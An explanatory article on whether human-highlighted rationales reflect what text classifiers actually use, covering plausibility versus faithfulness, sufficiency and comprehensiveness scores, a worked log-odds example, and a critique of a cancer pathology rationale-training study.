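# Do human rationales show what a text classifier actually uses?

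## Rationales, plausibility and faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that assigns documents to classes from a fixed list. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or pathology reports by the organ in which a tumour began. *From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024) defines the task as mapping a sequence of words to one or more labels. Most classifiers today learn this mapping from examples that people have labelled. For a new document, such a model computes a probability for each class and predicts the most probable one.

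Neural networks classify text well, but their calculations are too large for anyone to follow, and a hospital or a court may want to know why a document received its label. The people who labelled the examples can give reasons. For example, an annotator who decides that a report describes colon cancer can also highlight the words that led to that decision. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) introduced this practice. A human rationale, in that paper's sense, is the words or sentences that a person highlights as the reason for a text's label.

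Zaidan and colleagues wanted rationales for training. With only a label, a learning algorithm has to find which of the document's many features led to it, and a highlight narrows the search. Researchers later also used highlights as a standard for judging the explanations that software produces for a model's predictions. Both uses make most sense if the words that justify a label to a person also matter to the model, an assumption that may not hold.

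### A report with its rationale marked

Here is an invented pathology report whose correct label is "colon". The bold words are the rationale that an expert might highlight.

> Received from: Colorectal Surgery Clinic. History: man aged 67, colon surgery in 2019, new lesion in liver. Specimen: liver, needle biopsy. Stains: CK20 positive, CDX2 positive, CK7 negative. Diagnosis: **metastatic adenocarcinoma, consistent with a primary tumour in the colon.**

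The complement is everything outside the bold type, the text that remains when someone deletes the rationale. A computer can store the rationale as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each word inside it, and swapping the ones and zeros gives the complement. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, represent rationales this way and remove the other words entirely when they test a model on one part of a text.

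The complement here still contains a good deal of information. The earlier surgery and the pattern of the three stains, which is typical of tumours of the large bowel, both point to the colon. The clinic's name does too, but only because most of its patients have bowel disease. The word "liver" appears twice, although the tumour spread to the liver rather than starting there.

Some researchers also use "rationale" for an explanation that annotators write in their own words. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call these rationales abstractive and highlights extractive in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*. Experiments that delete or isolate the rationale need highlights, because an abstractive rationale may use words that are not in the document.

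### What annotators mark, and how much

Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to highlight words and phrases in film reviews that would recommend for or against seeing the film. Annotators were to "mark enough rationales to provide convincing support" for the label, without going out of their way to find everything. They could skim a plot summary even if they might miss something. Four annotators averaged between 5 and 11 highlighted passages per review. Of the passages chosen by the annotator who highlighted the fewest, 91% overlapped with a passage someone else had chosen, so much of the difference came from how many passages each person marked before stopping.

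Other projects ask annotators to mark all the evidence. Carton and colleagues describe a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators had to find every personal attack, and a set of short sentence pairs in which they had to mark every relevant word. With exhaustive marking, the correct rationale for a harmless Wikipedia comment is usually no highlight at all, because the reason for the label is that the comment contains no attack. Requests for exhaustive marking are rare, though. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that most instructions ask for something like the most useful sentences, or a short passage that is enough to support the label.

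The two kinds of marking can produce very different highlights. The best comparison comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that brings seven datasets with human rationales into one format. Because the original highlights in some of these datasets were incomplete, hired annotators marked some of the documents exhaustively. In film reviews, the original highlights cover 7.45% of the text and the exhaustive ones 19.10%. The exhaustive annotators marked more passages per review (about twelve, against eight) and longer ones. In full-length articles on clinical trials, the share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%, with medical professionals spending about half an hour on each article. The original and exhaustive figures come from different documents within each dataset, so the gap, though wide, is not a clean measure of the instruction's effect.

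Asking annotators for "all" the evidence may not be enough to get it. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) had 332 people label the same ten film reviews. One group was told to select the "most important" words and phrases, another to select "ALL" of them, and four more groups were given other wordings. The median share of words selected was between 8.7% and 13.4% in every group, with no significant difference. The software had a larger effect, as people who could drag the mouse across a phrase selected 14.2% of the words, while those who had to click each word separately selected 5.7%.

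Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, did find an effect of wording. They tried several vague requests, such as marking words that "support" the answer, and one precise request, which was to mark a word if removing it would lower your confidence in the answer. The precise request produced the shortest highlights on both of their datasets. The two results are compatible, because "all" and "most important" leave each person to decide what counts as evidence, whereas the removal test supplies a criterion. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues also checked each annotator's work on six documents against their own. Chiang and Lee point out that the published descriptions of benchmark datasets often omit the instructions. A reader then cannot tell whether an unmarked sentence is irrelevant or the annotator had already marked enough evidence.

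Even under identical conditions, people highlight different words. In the experiment by Sullivan and colleagues, annotators agreed nearly perfectly on the labels, but their agreement on the rationales was only about 0.3 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A single annotator's highlight is therefore one acceptable justification among several.

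Clinical highlights sometimes come from routine work. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on cancer registry data with highlights of this kind. Specialists had reviewed about a tenth of the reports that software had coded automatically. Where they disagreed with the software's diagnosis, they entered the right one and highlighted the text that supported it.

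### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation of a model's prediction is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach that prediction. Researchers often measure plausibility as overlap with human highlights. This is convenient, but low agreement between annotators limits how much a given overlap can mean.

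Suppose a model labels the invented report "colon" almost entirely because of the clinic's name. An explanation that highlights the diagnosis would be plausible but unfaithful. A pathologist would find it absurd to highlight "Colorectal Surgery Clinic" instead, but that explanation would be faithful, and more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

Many papers conflate plausibility and faithfulness. One cause is that people can judge plausibility by looking at an explanation, but they cannot judge faithfulness that way unless they already know how the model works, in which case they would not need the explanation. User tests do not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better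 decisions, even though the highlights would show nothing about how the model reaches a prediction. Conflating the two properties can do harm, for example if a judge mistakes a persuasive explanation of a reoffending prediction for an account of how the model actually reached it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies a complicated calculation, so a critic can always find an input it is wrong about. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of text.

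The annotator who highlighted the diagnosis was explaining a label and may never have seen a model. If someone uses that highlight to explain a particular model's prediction, calling it unfaithful means that it does not match what the model used, and is not a criticism of the annotator.

Much of the trouble in this area comes from using one highlight to answer three questions. The first is why "colon" is the correct label. That depends on medicine and the registry's coding rules, and the expert's highlight is good evidence about it. The second is why this model predicted "colon". Two classifiers that both label the report correctly may do so on different grounds, so a researcher has to experiment on the model, for instance by deleting words and checking how the probabilities change. The third is what a model could learn from the highlighted words. The only direct evidence is a training run,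 and its result will depend on how many highlights there are and the kind of text the model is later given. A classifier that ignores the diagnosis line today might have learned to use it from different training texts. If a model learns badly from highlights alone, that is no reason to think the expert highlighted the wrong words.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual numerical tests of faithfulness come from DeYoung and colleagues, who built on earlier work by Mo Yu and others and designed them for rationales that software extracts. Carton and colleagues applied them systematically to human rationales, with a small change that keeps both scores between 0 and 1:

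sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(complement))

The researcher first runs the model on the full document and notes the predicted class. Every p in the formulas is the probability of that class. The researcher then runs the model, without retraining it, on the rationale alone and on the complement alone. Sufficiency is high when the rationale alone nearly reproduces the original prediction. Comprehensiveness is high when removing the rationale sharply lowers the model's confidence. If the probability rises instead, the "max" sets the drop to zero. Carton and colleagues regard a rationale as faithful when it scores high on both.

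The formulas use the class that the model predicted, whether or not it is correct. If a model wrongly labels the invented report "liver", the scores measure how the expert's highlight affects the probability of "liver", even though the expert highlighted the text to support a different label.

A more practical problem is that sufficiency scores are easy to misread, because papers report them on two opposite scales. DeYoung and colleagues report the drop itself, so a lower number is better, and many later papers do the same. Metzner and colleagues use the bounded version, in which a higher number is better.

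| Measure | Carton and colleagues | DeYoung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale only)); high is good | p(full) − p(rationale only); low is good |
| Comprehensiveness | max(0, p(full) − p(complement)); high is good | p(full) − p(complement); high is good |

A sufficiency of 0.05 is thus close to ideal in one paper and very poor in another. If the drop is not negative, subtracting it from 1 converts one scale into the other. The original versions go below zero when the model becomes more confident on the shortened text.

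"Comprehensive" also has two meanings. In descriptions of datasets, a rationale is comprehensive if the annotator marked all the evidence. The comprehensiveness score, however, depends on a model's behaviour, so even an exhaustive highlight will score low if the model relies on something no annotator would count as evidence, such as the name of a clinic.

### Attribution, attention and the scores for classifiers

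An attribution method scores each input word by its estimated influence on a prediction. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a word shifted slightly. LIME, another common method, runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple, readable model to the results. Turning these scores into a highlight requires a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues took the top-scoring words up to the average length of the human rationales in the same dataset. With that cut-off, how thoroughly the annotators highlighted affects a method's evaluation scores, even if the method never uses their highlights.

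Attention weights are numbers inside many neural classifiers that set how much each word's representation contributes to the next step of the calculation. By the time the model applies these weights, each representation usually also contains information from the surrounding words, so a large weight on "colon" need not mean that the classifier relied on the word itself. Researchers nevertheless often treat attention weights as scores of each word's importance.

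Experiments that train classifiers usually report two scores for the predictions, accuracy and macro F1. Accuracy is the share of documents that the model labels correctly. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with all classes weighted equally. A class's F1 score combines precision, the share of documents the model put in the class that belong there, with recall, the share of documents belonging to the class that the model found. Accuracy and macro F1 can differ sharply in cancer data, where a few tumour sites account for most reports. A model that fails on every rare tumour may still have high accuracy, but its macro F1 will be low.

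## Why a good reason for a label need not be the model's reason

The words an expert highlights to justify the label "colon" do so independently of any classifier. Anyone who uses the highlight to explain a classifier's prediction is also claiming that the classifier relied on the same words. That may be true, but the quality of the highlight is not evidence for it.

### What a highlight is evidence of

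Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and describe what they contain as justifications for the true label. Justifying a label is easy to confuse with explaining a model because sufficiency and comprehensiveness also have an older meaning, which concerns the data alone. For Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a rationale is sufficient when

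p(label | rationale) = p(label | full text)

so that the rationale predicts the label as well as the whole document does. It is comprehensive when the complement leaves more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by at least a fixed margin. Neither condition involves a particular trained classifier, so a rationale that meets both may still score poorly on the model-based formulas of the same names.

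The cancer registry highlights are an extreme case. Each one corrects the coding software, so it cannot be the software's reason for its own prediction. Metzner and colleagues trained other classifiers on these highlights. They assume the highlights are plausible because experts made them, but treat their faithfulness as something to test.

A highlight may not even show all of the annotator's own reasoning. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, classifies highlights as evidence, meaning that they show which words matter but not how those words lead to the label. In one of Tan's examples, the task is to check whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The highlighted text is a sentence that names the album and another that begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". The reader has to work out that "It" means the album, a step that highlighting cannot show.

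Tan also cites psychological research which found that people's reports of their own mental processes can be very inaccurate. In admissions decisions, for instance, people can use legitimate information to justify a preference based on race. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) adds that people can give convincing reasons for a choice even after an experimenter has secretly altered its outcome. Such inaccuracy probably matters less for cancer coding than for admissions, since medical rules determine what justifies a site code, whatever the specialist noticed first. Still, inferring a model's reasons from a highlight takes two steps, from the highlight to the specialist's reasons and from those to the model's, and the first is already uncertain.

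### Why human approval cannot settle the matter

Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgments out of any test of faithfulness, because people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. They also want to exclude human-provided labels, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one, and a test based on the correct answers rewards explanations for showing what the model should have done. DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark measures agreement with human highlights, but they accept the main point, writing that such agreement does not establish that the model relied on the highlighted words.

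This shows only that approval would look the same whether or not models and people have different reasons, not that their reasons do differ. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the danger with an invented film review. A selector, trained to imitate human highlights, picks words from the review, and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone.

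A reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose that, in the training data, "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". The selector can then classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. A person would accept "disappointed" as the reason for the label, but it hides the influence of "Iran" on the prediction.

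The example shows that such things can happen, but not how often. The same paper contains some evidence of hidden signals in real systems of this kind. A separate classifier that received only the positions of the highlighted words could guess the systems' decisions more often than chance. On a set of short film-review texts, it was right between 52% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions the selectors chose therefore carried some information about the answer, although this does not prove that the predictors used it.

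Human approval can also favour the wrong attribution method. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) tested several gradient methods on models predicting a pronoun's gender from sentences such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because". A plausible explanation of a feminine prediction should give "bride" a higher score than "son". For one type of network, SmoothGrad passed this test 98% of the time and integrated gradients 88%. Ding and Koehn then replaced the nouns with others of the same gender, which should leave the model's way of deciding unchanged, and compared the word scores before and after. SmoothGrad's scores were less stable despite looking more plausible, with a correlation of 0.56 or lower, compared with at least 0.73 for integrated gradients.

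Stability is only a proxy for faithfulness, because nobody can be sure that swapping nouns leaves the model's calculation unchanged. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

### Do human labels push a model towards human reasons?

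There is still a good argument that human reasons are the best guess at what a classifier uses, even before anyone has tested it. The experts assigned the labels mostly by reading the diagnosis in each report, so the diagnosis goes with the label in nearly every report, whereas clinic names and turns of phrase vary. A classifier that has to label tens of thousands of varied reports correctly should therefore gain a great deal from learning to use the diagnosis.

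In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reject human highlights as a standard for faithfulness. But they concede that when attribution scores match the highlights, the match may well come from the model, since many attribution methods never use human highlights. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) likewise treats strong overlap with human highlights as a good sign that a method has picked sensible words, but allows that those words may not follow the network's actual reasoning.

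The reply is weak because training compares only the model's output with the label. If the diagnosis and the clinic's name point to the same label in every training report, a model that uses the clinic's name makes no more mistakes than one that uses the diagnosis, so training doesn't correct it. Training can correct it only on reports where the two point to different labels, and there may be few of these.

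If the pressure toward human reasons were strong, more accurate models should have reasons more like people's. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, tested this on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. People had written sentences to fool a model, then explained the right answer and the model's likely mistake. Prasad and colleagues counted a word as important to people if it appeared in the explanation, and used integrated gradients to score its importance to the model. As a baseline, they paired each example with the explanation of a different example.

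Most of the eight models did better than the baseline, so the pressure has some effect, but the correlations were small and did not rise with accuracy. BERT-base, a mid-sized network, had the highest correlation, 0.21 above the baseline, and got 48% of its answers right. ELECTRA-large, the most accurate network, got 58% right, but its correlation was only 0.07 above the baseline, which was not statistically significant. These figures come from examples that the models got wrong, where human reasons are least likely to show. They are evidence against the idea that more accurate models rely more on human reasons, but they don't show what happens when a model is right.

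*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), by contrast, found that for models that learn a task from a handful of examples, accuracy correlated strongly with agreement between the evidence they extracted and human highlights. But a more accurate model may also be better at finding the right passage, whether or not that passage led to its answer. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), language models could match the majority of human annotators on an ethical question while giving different moral grounds. For example, when asked whether someone deserved something, many models required a more formal entitlement than people did. Agreement on labels therefore does not guarantee agreement on grounds, although one model came close to people on both.

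Ju and colleagues trained a model on reading-comprehension questions, each with a passage and four possible answers, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. They then deleted the questions. A person could only have guessed what had been asked, but the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence.

The experiment rules out the assumption that a model trained on people's answers must need whatever people need to reach an answer. It does not quite show that the model never used the questions, because a model could use the question when it is given and still be able to reach the same answer from the passage and options alone.

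### A worked example in log-odds

Deletion tests examine the model directly, so they avoid the problem with human approval. They have limits of their own, which are easiest to see in a model simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a classifier decides only between "colon" and "not colon". It adds up contributions from the text to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability:

p(colon) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

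The score is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability for "colon". A score of 0 means a probability of one half, and positive scores favour "colon". The classifier's bias, its score for an empty text, is −0.5. The expert's rationale adds 2, and the rest of the report, the context, adds 3.

- Full report: −0.5 + 2 + 3 = 4.5, a probability of 0.989.
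- Rationale only: −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, a probability of 0.818.
- Complement: −0.5 + 3 = 2.5, a probability of 0.924.
- Empty text: −0.5, a probability of 0.378.

Sufficiency is 1 − (0.989 − 0.818) = 0.829, and comprehensiveness is 0.989 − 0.924 = 0.065. The rationale supplies 2 of the 5 points in favour of "colon", or 40% of the positive evidence, yet deleting it hardly changes the probability. This is because the context alone gives a probability of 0.924, and near 1 a large change in the score makes only a small change in the probability. If the context contributed nothing, the rationale would still add 2 points, but deleting it would lower the probability from 0.818 to 0.378, and comprehensiveness would be 0.440.

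Now compare this mixed model with three others that give the full report exactly the same probability.

| Model | Rationale only | Complement | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: rationale +2, context +3 | 0.818 | 0.924 | 0.829 | 0.065 |
| Context-only: rationale 0, context +5 | 0.378 | 0.989 | 0.389 | 0 |
| Either: +5 if at least one part is present | 0.989 | 0.989 | 1 | 0 |
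| Both: +5 only if the two parts are present together | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.389 | 0.611 |

Accuracy on reports like this one cannot separate the four models, but deleting parts of the text reveals a lot about how they differ. Sufficiency clearly distinguishes the mixed model from the context-only model, which does not use the rationale, but it cannot by itself distinguish the context-only model from one that requires both the rationale and its context. Comprehensiveness alone barely distinguishes the mixed model from the context-only model. It also gives the context-only and "either" models the same score of 0, although the rationale alone would be enough for the "either" model to predict the label.

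The context-only model's sufficiency of 0.389 is also misleadingly high, because an empty text would score the same. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling both sufficiency and comprehensiveness against the model's prediction for an empty text. After rescaling, sufficiency is 0.72 for the mixed model and 0 for the context-only model. The mixed model's comprehensiveness rises to 0.11, still far below the rationale's 40% share.

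Jacovi and Goldberg trace deletion tests to the assumption that each part of the text contributes independently of the others, though they don't endorse this assumption. The "either" and "both" models violate it. The mixed model satisfies it exactly in log-odds, but its comprehensiveness is still misleading.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found a similar problem in a version of these measures that deletes words one at a time and averages the resulting drops in the model's output. They built two additive models with four input features and gave each an exactly correct explanation of its own output. The explanation scored 0.90 for comprehensiveness on the model that relied mainly on one feature, and 0.75 on the model that spread its reliance over all four. Since both explanations were correct, the difference came entirely from the models. A low score for a human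 rationale may likewise reflect how widely a model spreads its reliance.

### What the scores leave out

The context's 3 points might come from the pattern of stains in the invented report, which is sound medical evidence, or equally from the words "Colorectal Surgery Clinic", an artifact of where the report was written. The mixed model would have the same four probabilities in both cases, and so the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Deletion scores alone therefore cannot show whether a model uses medical evidence beyond what the expert highlighted or relies on the clinic's name.

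A model that relies on the clinic's name can fail on other reports. Suppose the same clinic sends in a report on a tumour from another organ, and the diagnosis line now contributes −2. The clinic's name still adds 3 points, so the score is −0.5 − 2 + 3 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.622 and the wrong answer, "colon". A model that uses the stains would usually be right, because the stains would usually point away from the colon too.

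Once an experiment has identified the words that a model uses, a pathologist is the right person to judge whether they are good evidence. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg say that an explanation should let people understand the steps a model took, and that people can then judge whether those steps were reasonable.

### Four sources of a gap

Suppose a classifier labels a report correctly, but the expert's rationale has poor deletion scores. Carton and colleagues suggest that, broadly, either the rationale misses relevant information or the model uses the information improperly, perhaps because it has learned spurious associations. More specifically, the poor scores in this example have four possible sources. Words outside the rationale may have contributed to the prediction by adding proper evidence for the label, by repeating evidence already in the rationale, or despite not being proper evidence.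 The fourth possibility is that the model treats the remaining words differently when other words are missing.

- **An incomplete rationale** lacks evidence that properly bears on the label. In the *No Way Out* passage, as Carton and colleagues present it, the annotator left out the album's title, so the highlight gives a release date without showing what came out on it. Adding the missing words should raise sufficiency.
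- **Redundancy** means that the complement repeats the evidence. Carton and colleagues give the example of a comment with two personal attacks, of which the annotator marked one. The rationale can be fully sufficient and still have a comprehensiveness near 0. Deleting every copy of the evidence should bring the probability down.
- **Distribution shift** arises because a model trained on whole reports has rarely, if ever, met a fragment of a dozen words. If the mixed model took 1 point off the score of any very short text, sufficiency would fall from 0.829 to 0.633 with no change in what the rationale contributes to the full report. Training a model on short texts and testing it on short texts removes this mismatch.
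- **Reliance on artifacts** means that the model uses words, like the clinic's name, that predict the label only because of how the data came about. Detecting it takes knowledge of the subject, or reports in which the artifact and the correct label disagree.

The same four sources affect rationale-only models differently. Such a model is not trained on the evidence that an incomplete rationale omits, or on the artifacts that would help it on test reports from the same hospitals. The shift is also reversed, because the model trains on fragments and is tested on whole reports. Redundancy would help a model trained on complements do well, but it would not make a rationale-only model do badly.

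A mismatch between the human rationale and the model's reason can have more than one cause in the same report. The model may also have failed to learn what the highlighted words mean. If its predictions are right anyway, they must rest on other words, which may or may not be sound evidence. Metzner and colleagues mention limited coverage, distribution shift and artifacts as possible explanations for their results, and each would call for a different remedy.

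## Training on rationales alone: the cancer pathology experiment

If an expert's highlights contain everything a classifier needs, a classifier trained only on highlights should do about as well as one trained on whole documents. Metzner and colleagues tested this with cancer pathology reports, and also trained models on the reports with the highlights cut out. Models trained on whole reports did clearly better than those trained on highlights, but only slightly better than those trained on the leftover text.

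Metzner and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in July 2025, and no journal version seems to have followed. They describe it as the first to use human highlights from clinical documents to improve a classifier. However, *Enriched Annotations for Tumor Attribute Classification from Pathology Reports* (2020) had already proposed that annotators highlight the relevant lines of a pathology report so that a learning algorithm would not have to find them in a long text.

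### The reports and the highlights

The reports come from the cancer registries of New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah, which belong to SEER, the US National Cancer Institute's programme for collecting cancer statistics. Registrars had assigned each report one of 69 primary sites, the organ or tissue where the tumour began. Breast cancer accounts for 29% of the training reports, while the placenta and the trachea have fewer than ten each.

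Most electronic reports reach the registries as narrative text in labelled sections. SEER's registry manual, *Screening for Reportability* (2025), lists sections such as clinical history, nature of the specimen, gross and microscopic observations, final diagnosis and comments. Several sections may mention the primary site.

The training set has 87,252 reports, which average 594 words. It has 96,679 highlights, which average 13.6 words, or 4.1% of a report. About nine in ten reports have a single highlight. More than a third of the highlights have five words or fewer, and half of those for prostate cancer have only one or two. Metzner and colleagues discarded highlights of more than 128 words as probable errors.

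The test set has 22,012 reports, of which 2,446 have a highlight. The models make predictions without these highlights. All reports on the same tumour are in the same set, so a model could not score well by recognising a case from training.

Both models start from Clinical Longformer, a transformer (a neural network built around attention) already trained on medical text. It accepts up to 4,096 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the average training report has about 1,030. The base model classifies a report from the representation of a special marker at the start of the text. The second model adds an attention mechanism that weighs both single words and phrases. *Deformable phrase level attention* (2026) reports that transformers with this mechanism did best at extracting information about the cancer in tests on 629,908 pathology reports. Metzner and colleagues preferred these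 models to large language models because they take fewer resources to train repeatedly and are easier to inspect.

### The main comparison

Metzner and colleagues trained each model separately on highlights, on complements and on whole reports. They then tested every version on the same whole reports.

| Model | Training texts | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Rationales | 0.801 | 0.437 |
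| Base | Complements | 0.881 | 0.553 |
| Base | Whole reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |
| With phrase attention | Rationales | 0.780 | 0.426 |
| With phrase attention | Complements | 0.900 | 0.579 |
| With phrase attention | Whole reports | 0.900 | 0.597 |

Training on rationales instead of whole reports lowered the base model's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points and the second model's by 12. Training on complements lowered the base model's accuracy by 0.4 points and did not lower the second model's.

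The rationale-only models still learned a lot from relatively little text. The base model reached 80% accuracy after training on about 1.3 million words, compared with about 52 million in the whole reports. Always answering "breast" would be right for 26% of the test reports. The highlights must be dense with evidence, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the experts' choice of words, because Metzner and colleagues did not train a model on random passages of the same length.

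### Why the near-tie matters

A model can learn to classify these reports almost as well as from whole reports when every training report lacks a passage that an expert chose as the reason for its label. This complement result makes it harder to maintain that the highlighted words are the core of what a classifier learns from a whole report. The poor result for rationales alone would not rule that out, because fourteen words may be too few to learn from.

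A model trained on whole reports may rely heavily on the highlighted words, even if another model learns to classify reports about as accurately without them. Similar accuracy does not mean that the two models use the same evidence.

Metzner and colleagues had lost the original positions of the highlights, so they searched each report for the highlighted text and counted every occurrence as part of the rationale. This removed exact repetitions from the complements but left paraphrases. If an expert highlighted "primary tumour in the colon" and the comments section said "findings favour colonic origin", the second phrase would stay in the complement.

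Some complements may still contain highlighted text. The appendix describes a complement as the report minus the information in "a rationale", and there are exactly as many complements as highlights. This suggests that each complement leaves out one highlight, possibly with the report's other highlights still in place. Most reports have only one highlight, so this could affect at most 18.5% of the complements.

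A bigger limitation is that the deletions were specific to each report. A phrase that one specialist highlighted in one report could appear unhighlighted in hundreds of others, so a model could still learn the usual wording of a diagnosis from the complements as a whole. The test reports were also complete, so a model trained on complements may have classified a test report by its diagnosis line, as an expert would. The near-tie is good evidence that the training set was redundant, but not evidence that the model had learned to rely on something an expert would consider irrelevant.

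### What happens to rare cancers

Training on rationales lowered macro F1 by 0.130 for the base model and 0.171 for the second. Accuracy fell considerably less, so the models must have got worse on many of the less common sites. Even the models trained on whole reports handle many rare cancers badly, with a macro F1 of about 0.6.

Training on complements also lowered macro F1, by 0.014 and 0.018. Metzner and colleagues take this to suggest that the highlights provide essential information about rare cancers. This is plausible because a model can learn many indirect signs of breast cancer from thousands of reports, but when another cancer has only thirty reports, an explicit statement of the site may be the only sign that recurs often enough to learn.

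The evidence for this is thin, however, because eight sites have fewer than ten test reports each. On a site with three test reports, one correct prediction instead of none, with no false alarms, raises that site's F1 from 0 to 0.5 and the overall macro F1 by about 0.007. Two such predictions would offset the base model's entire loss in macro F1.

The published confidence intervals for macro F1, about ±0.007, are too narrow to allow for this. They match the formula for a simple proportion of 22,012 reports, which counts every report equally, whereas in macro F1 one report on a rare cancer can count as much as hundreds of reports on breast cancer. Still, complements scored lower with both models and also on a separate validation set of 19,385 reports, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

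### Short texts in training, long texts at test

The rationale-only models trained on highlighted fragments but classified reports averaging 549 words. Metzner and colleagues report no test of these models on highlights. The models' low scores therefore reflect both what they failed to learn from the highlights and what they failed to apply to much longer texts. Only experiments that also test on rationales can separate the two.

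The longer texts could mislead a model trained only on rationales. In a highlight chosen to justify the primary site, the name of an organ usually indicates where the tumour began. In a whole report, organs are also named as the source of a biopsy (the liver, in the invented report), in the patient's history, or as possibilities that the pathologist has ruled out. Training on whole reports corrects the errors a model makes by relying on these other mentions. Rationales rarely include such mentions, so a rationale-only model gets little of this correction before it is tested.

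One set of scores suggests that the second model did have this kind of trouble. Metzner and colleagues also ran the models on the whole reports in the training set. Each of these reports contains a passage that a rationale-only model had already seen in training with the correct label. The second model classified only 69.1% of them correctly, compared with 78.0% of new reports. The base model did better but still classified only 84.0% of the training reports correctly.

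All of these reports contained the highlighted evidence, so missing evidence cannot explain the errors. The surrounding text may have misled the models, or they may have learned the highlights poorly, which a test on the highlights would have shown. The training reports could also be harder to classify because of how they were selected.

### How the reports were selected

The highlights come from the review of automatically coded reports described in the first section, in which specialists highlighted text when they rejected the software's diagnosis. The software codes a report automatically only when its confidence is fairly high. Under the 2025 manual, SEER requires more than 97% accuracy for the most confident group of predictions, and registry staff check a random sample of the less confident group. If the highlights came only from rejected codes, the training set consists largely of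 reports that the software coded wrongly with fairly high confidence. Metzner and colleagues call this sampling bias a major limitation.

The numbers in their appendix do not fit that account well, though. It lists 172,120 reports with highlights for the primary site, and a pool of 1,572,346 reports from which Metzner and colleagues drew the validation and test sets. Even if the software had coded this whole pool, the tenth that specialists reviewed would be only about 157,000 reports, too few to supply all the highlighted reports even if the specialists had rejected the software's diagnosis every time. Either the specialists reviewed reports from a much larger pool, or they often highlighted text when they agreed with the software. The second possibility would make the training reports more ordinary than Metzner and colleagues suggest.

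The training set also leaves out reports with highlights only for tumour site. The project at first considered only reports with highlights for both site and type, and Metzner and colleagues never added the others after dropping tumour type from the study. The mix of registries also differs between the training and test sets. New Jersey supplied 83% of the training reports but 49% of the test reports, while Utah supplied 2% of the training reports and 15% of the test reports.

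Some test reports may also give no direct evidence for their label. In the related SEER data described in *Using case-level context to classify cancer pathology reports*, each label belongs to a tumour, and several reports may share it. A later report on a neighbouring organ would carry the original tumour's label even if it did not mention where that tumour began. The same could happen in this experiment, since the 87,252 training reports cover only 51,136 tumours.

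When specialists found no evidence for the site in a report, they wrote a comment instead of highlighting text. Metzner and colleagues left those reports out of training but did not filter the randomly selected test reports this way. A rationale-only model has learned only from explicit evidence, so it would have little basis for classifying a report without any. A model trained on complements or whole reports might have learned to use weaker clues.

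All three versions of each model learned from the same reports, so the selection alone cannot explain why training on rationales did worse than training on complements. The selection matters more in the next comparison, where some models received new reports.

### More highlights or more reports

Most of the study is about adding highlights to the whole reports as extra training texts, which is a more practical use of them. For comparison, Metzner and colleagues instead added the same number of new reports, drawn at random from other tumours and matched to the highlights' mix of cancer sites.

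| Added to the 87,252 reports | Base: accuracy | Base: macro F1 | Phrase attention: accuracy | Phrase attention: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| All 96,679 highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| 94,176 highlights with sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.890 | 0.586 | 0.904 | 0.620 |
| 80,950 highlights with sufficiency above 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.580 | 0.904 | 0.610 |
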